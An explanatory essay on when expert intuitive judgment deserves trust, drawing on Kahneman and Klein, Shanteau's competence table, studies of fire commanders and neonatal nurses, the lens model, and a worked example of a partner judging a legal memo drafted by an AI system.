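# When an expert's intuitive judgment can be trusted

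## Where expert intuitions come from, and why confidence is a poor guide to them

An intuitive judgment is one that comes to mind at once, without awareness of the cues that produced it. A fire officer feels that a building is about to collapse and orders his crew out. A nurse glances at a newborn and thinks it is ill. Neither can say why at first. Someone else, such as a colleague, manager or parent, then has to decide how much to trust the feeling, a problem psychologists have studied since the 1950s.

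Two research traditions have studied expert intuition, one skeptical and one admiring. The first goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in almost every comparison. Daniel Kahneman read Meehl's book as an army psychologist and spent much of his career studying the errors of intuitive judgment, an approach called "heuristics and biases". The other tradition, "naturalistic decision making", began with studies of chess masters and firefighters. Its researchers, including Gary Klein, observe skilled people in the field to learn how they perform so well. Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to work out where each side was right. They expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports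 that they agreed on most of what mattered.

Their argument depends on four terms. A cue is a feature of the case that the judge responds to, knowingly or not, such as a change in the color of a baby's skin. The criterion is the outcome or standard that determines whether a judgment is right; for the nurse, it is whether the baby has an infection. The validity of an environment is how stable the relationship is between the available cues and the criterion. Validity belongs to the situation, so if sick babies often change color and healthy ones seldom do, the ward has some validity even if no nurse has noticed. Feedback is what the judge later learns about whether the judgment was right, here the laboratory result.

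### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both start from the psychologist Herbert Simon's account in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), which describes intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A situation provides a cue, and the cue gives a person access to an answer stored in memory. Simon imagines a woman in Singapore telling two friends about a recipe. When one asks how long the dish should stay in the oven, she answers promptly. Simon thought she stated the theory rather well when she added that she has no system for such things and just uses her intuition, which is all a matter of experience.

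Everybody has this ability with faces. You recognize a friend across the street without knowing which features you relied on, and you could not describe your friend well enough for a stranger to pick them out of a crowd. Only the result of the process reaches consciousness. Simon modeled this kind of recognition on a computer with "productions", rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". For example, when a doctor notices some symptoms, a diagnosis comes to mind, which in turn brings up a prognosis and a treatment. Simon compared the whole store of rules to an encyclopedia with a good index.

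Chess gives some idea of how many patterns an expert can store. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. Simon and William Chase later estimated that a master recognizes 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and that a strong player needs about a decade of serious play to learn them. Simon also noted that when a master plays many weaker opponents at the same time, with hardly any chance to look ahead, the master's play gets only a little worse, because most of the skill lies in recognizing patterns.

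This account explains why intuition is fast and why experts often can't say how they reached a judgment. But a judgment drawn from memory can still be wrong, because people can learn false patterns from experience as well as true ones.

### One option at a time

Unlike Simon's cook, who has time to answer a familiar question, fire commanders face unfamiliar ones and have seconds to decide. Klein's study of these commanders turned recognition into a model of how experts decide what to do. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years of firefighting experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over it along a timeline. The 32 incidents they collected contained 156 decision points, moments at which more than one course of action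 was open.

The researchers had expected the commanders to narrow their options to two and compare them, but they found any sign of a commander weighing one option against another in fewer than 12 percent of the decisions. In 127 of the 156 decisions, the commander recognized the situation as typical of a kind he knew, and knew the right thing to do as soon as he recognized it. The commanders did not feel that they had been making decisions. They made more than three quarters of the decisions in under a minute.

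Klein and colleagues called their description the recognition-primed decision model. It runs as follows.

1. The commander sizes up the scene: what he sees, what is causing it, what he wants to achieve. He matches this to a prototype, a general picture of a type of fire that he has built up over many fires.
2. The prototype brings with it some expectations about what will happen next, and a queue of typical actions with the most typical at the front.
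3. He takes the first action and, if there is time and any doubt, imagines carrying it out in this particular place.
4. If it works in his imagination, he gives the order. If it nearly works, he modifies it. If he cannot repair it, he drops it and takes the next one.

One rescue shows all the steps. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the metal supports of a sign, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard equipment, a Kingsley harness, which goes on from the front. He pictured his crew turning her over to attach it, which would endanger everyone, and then attaching it from behind, which would strain her back, so he rejected it. The next standard device, a Howd strap, had the same fault, and he could think of no other way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered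 the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to their ladders, which buckles on easily from behind, and he ordered one. He decided in less than a minute and never compared two options side by side.

Ladder belts fit sturdy people in thick coats, but the woman was slender, and she slipped through hers and fell. Luckily, a second crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realized only afterwards that a plain rope around her wrists would have been better. The procedure finds an action that looks workable without searching for the best one, and the expert may never consider an option that the prototype doesn't bring to mind.

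Experts can also recognize when a situation doesn't fit a familiar pattern. Another officer led his men into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the heart of the fire at the back. The water didn't have the effect he expected, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor fell in. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought he was reacting to a break in a pattern he knew well, the way heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together.

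The study is good evidence of how commanders think, or at least of how they remember thinking. The interviewers looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and accepted another description only when they found none, so they are very unlikely to have led the officers to this result. But the officers were describing past decisions, some from years earlier, and the team did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision in the same way. More importantly, the 127 matches don't measure accuracy, because Klein and colleagues were not studying whether the decisions were correct. They noted errors of judgment in some of the incidents.

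### What the nurses were seeing

If intuition is recognition, a patient interviewer should be able to uncover the cues behind it. In a 1993 study, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not say how they did it, so the researchers took them through particular cases, moment by moment, and uncovered a range of cues and patterns. According to Kahneman and Klein, some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall later confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and helped turn them into a training program for new nurses.

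A follow-up on another disease shows more clearly what such cues look like. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a premature baby's bowel and kills 20 to 40 percent of the infants who get it. The early signs are a slightly larger belly, hidden blood in the stool, irritability or reduced activity, and changes in color. Nearly every infant on the ward shows some of these at some time, and a nurse can explain away almost any one of them.

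The nurses had learned which combinations of signs matter and in what order the signs appear. One or two early signs in the gut made them mildly suspicious, so they looked for more. Two or more, together with signs of infection such as a change in color, usually led them to call a doctor or the charge nurse. A hard or discolored abdomen meant that the baby needed help immediately. The textbooks of the time mostly listed the signs without separating early from late.

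Militello expected the 14 highly experienced nurses, who averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, to assess babies differently from the five who averaged two. She found few differences, and suggested that two years may be long enough to learn how to make these assessments. Five nurses are too few to settle the question, and she compared strategies, not success rates. Still, her finding is a reason to be cautious about judging people's skill by their years of experience.

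### The other source of intuitions

Some judgments that come to mind immediately don't come from experience with similar cases. Kahneman used this example for decades. Julie is about to graduate from college, and she read fluently at the age of four. What is her grade point average?

When asked to guess the college grade average of someone who could read at four, most people find that a high number comes to mind. They cannot be recognizing a pattern, because they have no stock of cases that link early reading to college grades. According to Kahneman and Klein, they judge how impressive it is to read at four and then pick a grade average that is about equally impressive. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one without realizing it. It is the essence of what Kahneman means by a heuristic, a mental shortcut that gives an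 answer without the knowledge the question requires.

An example with invented numbers shows the error in the intuitive answer. Suppose Julie's early reading put her two standard deviations above the average child, ahead of about 98 percent of children. Suppose also that college grades average 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that early reading and college grades correlate at 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The intuitive answer matches her grades to her reading, which puts her two standard deviations above average again, at 3.9. This treats the correlation as if it were 1. The best statistical guess multiplies her lead by the actual correlation, which puts her 0.6 standard deviations above average, at 3.34. She is probably a somewhat better student than most, but her early reading doesn't support a stronger prediction.

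Shortcuts of this kind are often harmless, as heuristics researchers have always said, but they argue that intuitions from heuristics deserve less trust than intuitions from specific experience. Heuristics can mislead professionals too. Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's account of baseball scouts, who gave too much weight to whether a young man looked like a ballplayer, even though they had every opportunity to learn which players would succeed.

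### The officer candidates

Kahneman had experienced the problem himself. During his national service in the Israeli army, he helped assess candidates for officer training. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests, the "leaderless group challenge", a method borrowed from the British Army in which assessors watched a group of soldiers solve a problem together. There were also interviews and other field tests. By the end, he felt strongly that he knew each man and could predict his performance in training and later in combat.

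Every few months the assessors could compare their forecasts with the officer-school commanders' opinions of the same cadets. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman called the forecasts "largely useless". Errors in the commanders' own judgments would have lowered the measured accuracy, but would hardly explain why the forecasts predicted almost nothing.

Kahneman knew the statistics and believed them, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity, using "validity" in the older sense of a judgment's power to predict. The assessors regularly got unfavorable feedback, yet their feeling of insight persisted. Either the tests contained no cues to a man's future as an officer or the assessors were responding to the wrong ones; the figures don't show which.

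### Two conditions, and no inner sign

Kahneman and Klein give two necessary conditions for skilled intuition, which explain what the nurses had that Kahneman lacked in his officer assessments. First, the environment must be valid enough, meaning that it contains cues associated with the outcome, even if nobody can name them. Second, the judge must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough talent to develop real skill eventually if both conditions hold, but they attribute correct intuitions to luck if either is missing.

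Their examples illustrate the first condition. A burning building that is about to collapse very likely gives some early sign, and so does an infant who is about to show obvious symptoms. A stock that is about to rise gives no sign the public can see, because buyers would already have acted on it and driven up the price. So they would trust the commander and the nurse over the trader, however experienced the trader is.

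A situation can offer valid cues even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a lot of chance, but some bets are still better than others, and players can learn to tell which. Even where valid cues exist, people may be unable to learn them, either because the situation is too rare for anyone to have practiced on it or because the setting is what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls "wicked", with feedback that is missing, delayed or misleading.

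Both conditions are deliberately about the outside world and the expert's history in it. Kahneman and Klein think that asking the expert how sure he is, though far more convenient, does not work, because nothing in the experience of having an intuition shows where it came from. The number for Julie's grades comes to mind in the same way as the nurse's sense of alarm, quickly and effortlessly, with no competing answer to raise a doubt.

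Experts can be very good at noticing that a case is odd, as the commander was when he sensed a mismatch in the burning house and fled. But noticing that one's own judgment rests on a substituted question is a different task, and Kahneman and Klein see little sign that even experts are skilled at it.

Confidence depends mostly on how well the pieces of evidence fit together. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said that people who can construct a simple and coherent story will feel confident however poorly it is grounded in reality. This does more harm than it may seem to, because pieces of evidence often fit together because they repeat the same information.

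Suppose an assessor has two cues to a candidate's later performance, each of which correlates with it at 0.3. If the cues are uncorrelated with each other, the best combination of the two correlates with performance at 0.42. If they correlate with each other at 0.9, the best combination reaches only 0.31, so the second cue adds almost nothing.[^1] Perhaps one cue is how forcefully the candidate spoke in the group and the other is how forcefully he spoke in the interview. Yet the assessor feels more confident with the correlated cues, because they nearly always agree, whereas independent cues often disagree and leave him in doubt. Kahneman and Klein conclude that evidence that is both redundant and flimsy tends to produce too much confidence. The judge then speaks too assertively, and other people believe him more than they should.

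Kahneman and Klein say only that the correlation between confidence and accuracy "is not consistently high", and in some professions people do seem to know their limits. Klein has found that weather forecasters and structural engineers tend to refuse questions outside their competence. He and Kahneman connect this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. One therefore has to look at a profession's feedback before deciding how far to trust its members' confidence.

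### Where the two men still differ

The agreement has limits, some of which affect how strictly a reader should apply the two conditions. Both men think most intuitive judgments are sound, but they have different hunches about how common the exceptions are, and neither offers a count. Their hunches probably differ because they have different experts in mind. Klein has spent his time with firefighters and others who quickly suffer the consequences of their mistakes, sometimes physically. Kahneman thinks of psychotherapists, intelligence analysts and people in finance, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments but little clear feedback on their long-term ones.

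Kahneman and Klein also hold experts to different standards. In Klein's field, an expert is someone whom colleagues recognize as one of the best, ideally because of her record. They might say, for example, that a fire would not have spread so far if she had been in charge. Kahneman's side prefers to compare the expert with a formula that makes the best possible use of the same information. An experienced clinician can easily do better than every novice and still do worse than a weighted sum of a few variables. Which standard to use seems to depend on what would replace the expert. Nobody has a formula for the case of the woman on the overpass, so the right comparison there is the best available commander. Formulas do exist for personal loans and have largely replaced loan officers, and Kahneman and Klein agree that the decisions are now fairer, faster and cheaper.

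Kahneman and Klein disagree most about formal methods. William Grove and colleagues compared clinical judgment with mechanical prediction across 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Klein does not dispute such results, but he points out that building a formula requires the right list of variables, a criterion that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies the cost, and conditions that will not soon change. When organizations resist formal methods or the methods disappoint in practice, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tends to see a reason to doubt the methods.

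Klein and Kahneman disagreed in the same way about checklists in their interview with McKinsey Quarterly. Klein wants his pilot to use one before takeoff, but he trusts checklists less in murky situations, where it takes expertise to tell whether a condition on the list has been met. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in murky situations, to curb overconfidence. He would also delay intuition until the information has been gathered, while Klein worries that people would miss insights by waiting. But Klein was blunter than Kahneman about trusting one's gut. He said one should never do so if that means acting on the feeling without further worry. He treats a gut feeling as a data point to examine deliberately before acting.

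They still disagreed about problems that are new or nearly new. Klein thinks executives facing a big strategic decision should still listen to their intuitions, because such situations have some structure even if their validity is not high. Kahneman is warier of any expert who has not dealt with the same kind of problem many times before. He said that people have expertise in some domains and not in others, and that experts do not know exactly where the boundary is.

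[^1]: If two cues each have a correlation of r with the outcome and a correlation of c with each other, their best combination has a correlation of r√(2/(1 + c)) with the outcome.

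## Naming the exact judgment: which tasks experts do well and badly

If experts do not know exactly where their skill ends, the people who rely on them have to find out some other way. Knowing an expert's profession is not much help, because the same experienced doctor may be very good at recognizing measles and poor at guessing which patients will finish their antibiotics. So before checking for cues and feedback, people need to name the task, meaning a particular judgment about a particular kind of case, with a criterion that would show whether the judgment was right.

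Psychologists came to this advice through a dispute. By the early 1990s, researchers who studied judgment and decision making had shown many times that experts make flawed decisions, partly because they use the same heuristics as everyone else. Cognitive scientists, meanwhile, had found that experts were competent and thought differently from novices in nearly every respect. In *Competence in experts*, James Shanteau (1992) thought that both groups were right about the experts they had studied, but had studied different kinds. Decision researchers had mostly chosen people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly chosen people whose subject matter is stable, such as physicists.

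### Shanteau's theory and his table

Shanteau proposed a "Theory of Expert Competence", in which competence depends on five components:

1. enough knowledge of the domain;
2. the psychological traits associated with experts;
3. the cognitive skills to make tough decisions;
4. the ability to use appropriate decision strategies;
5. a task with suitable characteristics.

Experts need more than knowledge. HRM Guide, a website on personnel management, quotes Shanteau as saying that plenty of studies describe people who know a great deal and cannot apply it, and that he himself might once have explained expertise by knowledge alone, as most people would. Traits, skills and strategies also matter, and so does the task, which Shanteau thought earlier research had paid too little attention to. A stockbroker can be well informed, clever and methodical and still fail, because his job is to predict share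 prices.

Shanteau sorted professions by how well their members had performed in published studies. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, he found evidence of expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

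He looked for features of the work that separated the two groups and arrived at ten pairs. The right-hand column gives examples.

| Goes with good performance | Goes with poor performance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli | A soil sample stays the same while the judge handles it. A patient in therapy changes from week to week. |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behavior | A grain inspector grades wheat. A personnel selector predicts how an applicant will act at work. |
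| Experts agree on the stimuli | Experts disagree on them | Chess players agree about what is on the board. Two psychiatrists may disagree about which of a patient's remarks matter. |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Astronomers can predict an eclipse. Stockbrokers cannot predict next month's prices. |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | People forgive a weather forecaster a wet weekend. They expect a court judge to get every verdict right. |
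| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | An insurance analyst sees thousands of similar policies. An intelligence analyst may see a given crisis once. |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | A chess player knows the result the same day. An admissions officer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | A laboratory can measure the clay in a soil sample. No instrument measures whether a prison sentence is just. |
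| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | An accountant can check a balance sheet line by line. An impression of someone's character is hard to take apart. |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | A test pilot has instruments and checklists. A psychotherapist has few of either. |

The pair about errors links good work to jobs that tolerate some mistakes, even though one would expect it to go with strict standards. This is probably because people who can admit a mistake can study it, while those in a job that tolerates none have a strong reason to explain their mistakes away.

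Kahneman and Klein recognized their own two conditions in this list's entries for predictability, repetition and feedback. They noted that Shanteau also counted static stimuli as favorable, which is not one of their conditions. The list is longer and less tidy than their account, but it is more practical for someone deciding whether to trust a judgment, because it is much easier to tell whether a task repeats, or whether a laboratory could check the answer, than to tell how valid an environment is.

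### Professions that stand on both lists

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they had done well in some studies and badly in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some of a profession's tasks but not at others, and they believe it is typical of professionals.

The neonatal nurses recognized infection early, but other nursing research has found poorer judgment. In *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, Fergus Bolger (1995) cites a 1981 nursing study by Shanteau and colleagues as one of several in which professionals relied on too little of the available information, or on irrelevant information. Bolger also describes how a profession's habits can make its members worse at a task. Doctors who practice defensively, to avoid lawsuits, are likely to diagnose and treat too many illnesses. Such a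 doctor might be good at recognizing disease but bad at judging whether a patient needs an operation.

Auditors may be good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company, and much worse with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein got this example from Shanteau in a personal communication and cite no published comparison, but the table makes it easy to believe. An unpaid invoice is a fixed record. The auditor can ask the customer whether the debt is real, and within a few months she can see whether the customer has paid. Fraud is behavior, and the person committing it adapts to what auditors look for. It is also rare enough that an auditor may knowingly meet only a few cases in a career. Worst of all, a fraud she misses looks to her like an honest set of books, so she will remember it as a job done well.

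In Kahneman and Klein's example from finance, an analyst may be skilled at judging how well a company will do and have no skill at judging whether its shares are too cheap. This example is subtler because the two tasks use the same knowledge. Suppose she forecasts, correctly, that a company's profit will rise from $10 million to $12 million. If other investors also expect $12 million, the price already reflects it, and her forecast gives no reason to buy. To judge correctly that the shares are cheap, she has to be right about something other investors have wrong. Attribute substitution seems likely here, since "is this a good company?" is much easier to answer than "is this share underpriced?"

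Kahneman and Klein came to the idea with different cases in mind, and each kind of case needs its own check. Klein thinks of an expert who does her usual job in an unfamiliar situation, such as a firefighter in a skyscraper whose supports have lost their heat shielding. The check is whether she has seen cases like this before, and Klein would say that a good expert often notices on her own that something is odd. Kahneman thinks of an expert who takes knowledge that serves her well for one purpose and uses it for another. The check is whether she has had to answer this question before. She is less likely to notice the problem herself, because she already knows the company, its accounts and the people who run it, and only the question is new.

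Within what looks like a single skill, experts can be better at some tasks than others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) point out in *Domain General Models of Expertise* that a musician may play superbly from memory but sight-read badly. In chess, by contrast, one kind of test is enough, because playing well consists of choosing good moves.

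*A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (Green, Rao and Rothschild, 2016) suggests that skill carries over only between very similar tasks. The experts in the study faced a task with exactly the same logic as one they were good at, but in a different context. Their performance plummeted without the familiar cues. The researchers concluded that the experts' skill had been more a matter of learned shortcuts than of understanding the underlying concept. This is what one would expect if intuition is recognition, because a remembered pattern is no use when the new cues don't resemble it. So an expert won't necessarily be good at a new task just because it is "really the same problem".

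Shanteau's list of poor performers includes court judges, but Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, later argue that judges, like other experts, should be assessed on the specific tasks their work requires, not on general characteristics of expertise. They consider this both fairer to the judges and more useful. A trial judge who rules on the same points of procedure every week, and is corrected by a higher court when she is wrong, could become very good at those rulings, but she will rarely find out whether a witness she believed was lying.

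### Agreement with oneself and with others

Accuracy is often hard to measure, so researchers have also compared domains by reliability, meaning how closely a judge agrees with himself on repeated cases or how closely several judges agree with each other. They usually express both as correlations.

In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued that people cannot all be experts at a task if they disagree about it. He then found that the diagnoses of three expert pathologists correlated with each other at only 0.55 on average. In another study, livestock judges rated the overall breeding quality of pigs. When each judge rated the same animals again, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.96 on average, but the correlation between different judges was only 0.50. Each judge seems to have used a consistent method that differed from those of the other judges.

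Disagreement of this size limits how accurate a group of experts can be. If two judges' ratings correlate at 0.50, they cannot both correlate above 0.87 with the true quality of the pigs, because ratings that close to the truth would agree more with each other. (The limit is √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the judges.) At 0.55, the pathologists' figure, the limit is 0.88. Judges can still be highly skilled within these limits, but at least one of any two is missing something, unless there is no single true quality and the judges value different things.

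Other experts agree much more. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, in *Psychometrika*, collects correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. Among people who estimated how many pages of advertising would sell in a year, the correlation was 0.60. The paper cites a 2001 comparison by Shanteau for the large differences between domains. Agreement also varies widely within a domain, so a figure of 0.76 for medicine would be a poor guide to Einhorn's pathologists.

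A high correlation between experts does not show that they are right. Economists who learned from the same textbooks and look at the same data will tend to make the same mistakes. The pig judges' consistency of 0.96 does not prove skill either, since a judge can be consistent about the wrong features, and one who gives every pig the same score is perfectly consistent. The CWS index, which Shanteau later developed with David Weiss, therefore also measures how well a judge tells one case from another. Low figures are more informative, because an expert who cannot reproduce his own judgments can't be very accurate by any criterion.

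### How well the table holds up

Shanteau's table lists livestock judges among the good performers, and he counts agreement among experts about the stimuli as one mark of a good domain. Livestock judges are a problem for the table because they disagree about a pig's overall grade. They may agree about its features, such as its length or the set of its legs, and disagree only when they combine these into a grade. This is plausible, but one could explain away almost any exception in a similar way.

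Soil judges are also on the list of experts who perform well. But Shanteau and Gaeth found in 1984 that expert soil judges took account of materials in the samples that were irrelevant to the categories they were distinguishing. Bolger doubts that a lack of feedback explains this, since objective soil tests are not hard to get. He suggests that the same materials matter in other common soil tasks, so the judges may have considered them out of habit. If he is right, even soil judges have fractionated expertise, meaning that they do some tasks in their field well and others badly.

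The table's first row has more serious exceptions. Test pilots and fire commanders both work with changing stimuli. Klein admired the fire commanders' skill, though his team did not measure how often they were right. Better evidence comes from people who state probabilities. Murphy and Winkler found in 1984 that meteorologists were well calibrated, meaning that when they gave rain a 70 percent chance, it rained about 70 percent of the time. Keren found the same of professional bridge players in 1987, and Bruce and Johnson of racetrack bookmakers in 2003. Weather, card play and betting all change quickly, but their outcomes arrive soon, come often and cannot be disputed. Good feedback therefore seems able to make up for a changing situation, so someone using the table should give the rows on predictability, repetition and feedback more weight than the one on static stimuli.

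The table as a whole is also open to doubt, because Shanteau looked for the ten characteristics after he knew which professions had done well. With only about 20 professions to compare, some characteristics will fit by luck or because they tend to occur alongside the ones that matter. Researchers also tested the professions in different ways. Decision researchers often compared clinical psychologists with a statistical formula, while cognitive scientists usually compared physicists or chess masters with beginners, which is a far easier standard to meet, so the two lists may partly reflect who did the testing.

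Experienced clinical psychologists fail even the easier test of outperforming people with less experience. Bolger describes a 1989 review by Garb of more than fifty comparisons between clinical psychologists and novices. Training improved accuracy significantly, but experience added almost nothing, and graduate students did as well as people who had practiced for years.

Other studies may have been unfair to experts. Bolger says that many of them used very small samples, tasks that the experts never do at work, or people who had the title of expert without the skill. He cites Smith and Kida's review of 25 studies of auditors and accountants, which found most of the standard biases, including overconfidence and neglect of base rates (how common something is to begin with). Many of these biases were smaller when the participants had more experience or knew the task from work. Larrick and Feiler,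 in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn of the opposite mistake, since researchers who pick experts by reputation and then study how they reason may never establish that these people perform better than anyone else.

Problems with the table's favorable characteristics are not always easy, since chess has most of them and takes a decade to master. But the table shows where experts tend to perform well, not where they outperform novices. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics*, a study of how experts and novices solve problems, starts from the hypothesis that the gap between them is widest when a problem is moderately structured and narrowest at both extremes. On a complex, moderately structured problem, the experts used fewer but more diagnostic pieces of information than the novices, and their answers were more accurate and closer together. Other findings fit both ends of the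 hypothesis. Bolger mentions an experiment in which rated chess players noticed a check no faster than unrated ones, probably because the positions had so few pieces that anyone could do it. Garb's psychologists are at the other end, where there was little to learn from experience.

Shanteau recognized that domains can move from one column to the other. Medieval smiths working with early steel had few of the favorable conditions, while modern metallurgists have nearly all of them. A profession partly builds its own decision aids, objective tests and agreement about what to look at as it becomes competent, so these conditions may result from expertise rather than cause it. Predictability is different, because a profession can't make share prices predictable by agreement.

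Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, concentrate on the characteristics that people can change. They attribute low competence in some fields to outcomes that are hard to measure, poor feedback, and a lack of accurate assessment tools or decision aids. They use these differences to explain the "process–performance paradox", in which people with an expert's knowledge and speed do not always perform better. They also conclude that advice on improving a profession has to suit the level of competence it has already reached, a point Shanteau's lists only hint at. For example, telling admissions officers to practice more would achieve little until the college had decided what counts as a successful student and recorded which students succeeded.

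### One legal memo, four judgments

Suppose a law firm asks an AI system for a memo on whether a client, a small manufacturer, can end a supply contract over repeated late deliveries. A senior partner reads the memo and immediately says it is good. Her grade combines at least four separate judgments, much as a grade for a pig's overall breeding quality combines separate traits, and her colleagues may well weigh them differently. These judgments fall in very different parts of Shanteau's table.

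| Judgment | What she is judging | Does the task repeat? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The citations exist | A fixed text | In every memo | Immediate, from a legal database |
| The argument follows | A fixed text | Often, in its parts | Fairly quick, from colleagues and opponents |
| A court will accept it | A judge's behavior | Depends on the court and the question | Slow, and only if there is a ruling |
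| The client will be better off | What the client, the supplier and others do | Hardly ever | Mostly missing |

Checking whether the citations exist is about as favorable as a task can be. The text does not change, each citation is a separate item, and a search settles the question in a minute. Because the search is so quick, the partner's intuition hardly matters. An invented case can have a believable name, court and date, so a feeling that the citations look right is much less reliable than looking them up.

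Whether the argument follows is still a question about a fixed text, and a lawyer can break the argument into steps. The memo might argue that repeated late delivery is a serious breach, that a serious breach lets the buyer end the contract after giving written notice, and that the client's email in March was written notice. The partner can test each step against the cases and the contract, and may find a clause that says notice must be sent by post. She has read thousands of such arguments, and colleagues and opposing lawyers have been telling her for years where hers were weak, so her sense that a step is wrong deserves attention. It deserves more than a feeling that the memo is sound, because smooth writing can hide a missing step, and an experienced reader may supply it without noticing.

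Predicting whether a court will accept the argument is closer to the tasks experts do badly. It is a prediction of behavior, and Bolger names law as a field where unique problems make general rules hard to learn. The ruling comes months later, if at all, and the court may decide for the client on a ground the memo never mentioned. But a lawyer who brings the same kind of motion before the same few judges every month has a repeated task and regular results. Those judges may also be easier to predict than the size of the case file suggests, since Ebbesen and Konecni found in 1975 that judges setting bail used only a small part of the information available to them. On a new question in an unfamiliar court, the same lawyer must rely mostly on her general knowledge of the law. The firm should ask her how many rulings of this kind she has predicted and how often she was right.

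Nearly every row of the table counts against trusting the partner's judgment that the client will be better off. The client may win the right to leave the contract and then discover that nobody else makes the part. The supplier may offer a discount, sue, or go bankrupt. The partner might know the client's business well enough to spot an obvious disaster. But most of her confidence comes from the parts of the job where she has been right and found out quickly, and it feels the same to her here. Even next year's accounts will not show whether she was right, because nobody will know how the year would have gone with the old supplier.

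## Checking whether the situation contains cues that predict the outcome

The next step after naming the judgment is to check whether the expert can observe anything related to the right answer. The law partner may have read ten thousand memos, but she can't have learned from them how a contract dispute will end unless disputes with different outcomes also look different beforehand.

Validity is a property of the environment rather than the judge. People can fail to develop skill in a valid environment, as the baseball scouts showed, but they cannot develop it where there are no valid cues. Some will still be right by luck. Kahneman and Klein warn that these people are prone to an illusion of skill, and cite finance as a rich source of examples.

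The environment includes whatever information the expert can get. A sailor predicting the next day's weather in 1850 looked at the same sky as a forecaster today, but he had no satellite pictures and no measurements from 500 miles upwind. The modern forecaster works in a more valid environment because she has more cues.

### Uncertain outcomes, valid cues

Kahneman and Klein count poker, bridge, and even warfare as valid environments despite their uncertain outcomes, because the best moves reliably improve the chance of success.

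Suppose a poker player has four hearts, counting the shared cards on the table, and a fifth would win her the hand. One card is still to come. Of the 46 cards she can't see, nine are hearts, so her chance of winning is about 20 percent. If she must pay $10 to stay in for a pot of $100, she will lose about four times out of five but still gain about $11.50 a hand on average. If she must pay $50, she will lose about $21 a hand on average. The cards and the size of the bet distinguish good calls from bad ones, and this relationship stays the same from night to night.

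Poker players often lose hands they played correctly and sometimes win hands they should have folded, so their judgment is better measured by their profit over many hands. Similarly, if a doctor recommends an operation with a 90 percent success rate and the patient dies, that one death is little evidence of whether the advice was right.

### The lens model

Cues predict outcomes to varying degrees, which psychologists can measure. In the 1950s Egon Brunswik proposed that a judge sees the outcome only through cues, much as an eye sees an object through a lens. The cues are related to both the outcome and the judgment, and the judge is accurate to the extent that these two sets of relationships match. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) uses an equation from 1964 that quantifies these relationships.

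Take an estate agent who guesses what 100 houses will sell for. The cues are floor area, age and distance from the station. A researcher multiplies each cue by a weight, adds up the results, and adjusts the weights until the sum comes as close as possible to the actual prices. He then finds a second weighted sum that comes as close as possible to the agent's guesses. The lens model equation links the agent's accuracy to these two sums:

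r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Each term is a correlation.

- r_a, or "achievement", is the agent's accuracy, the correlation between her guesses and the actual prices.
- R_e, or environmental predictability, is the correlation between the actual prices and the first weighted sum. It measures how well the cues predict the criterion.
- R_s, or response consistency, is the correlation between the agent's guesses and the second weighted sum. It is low if she weights the cues one way on Monday and another way on Tuesday.
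- G, or matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the agent gives the cues roughly the importance they deserve.
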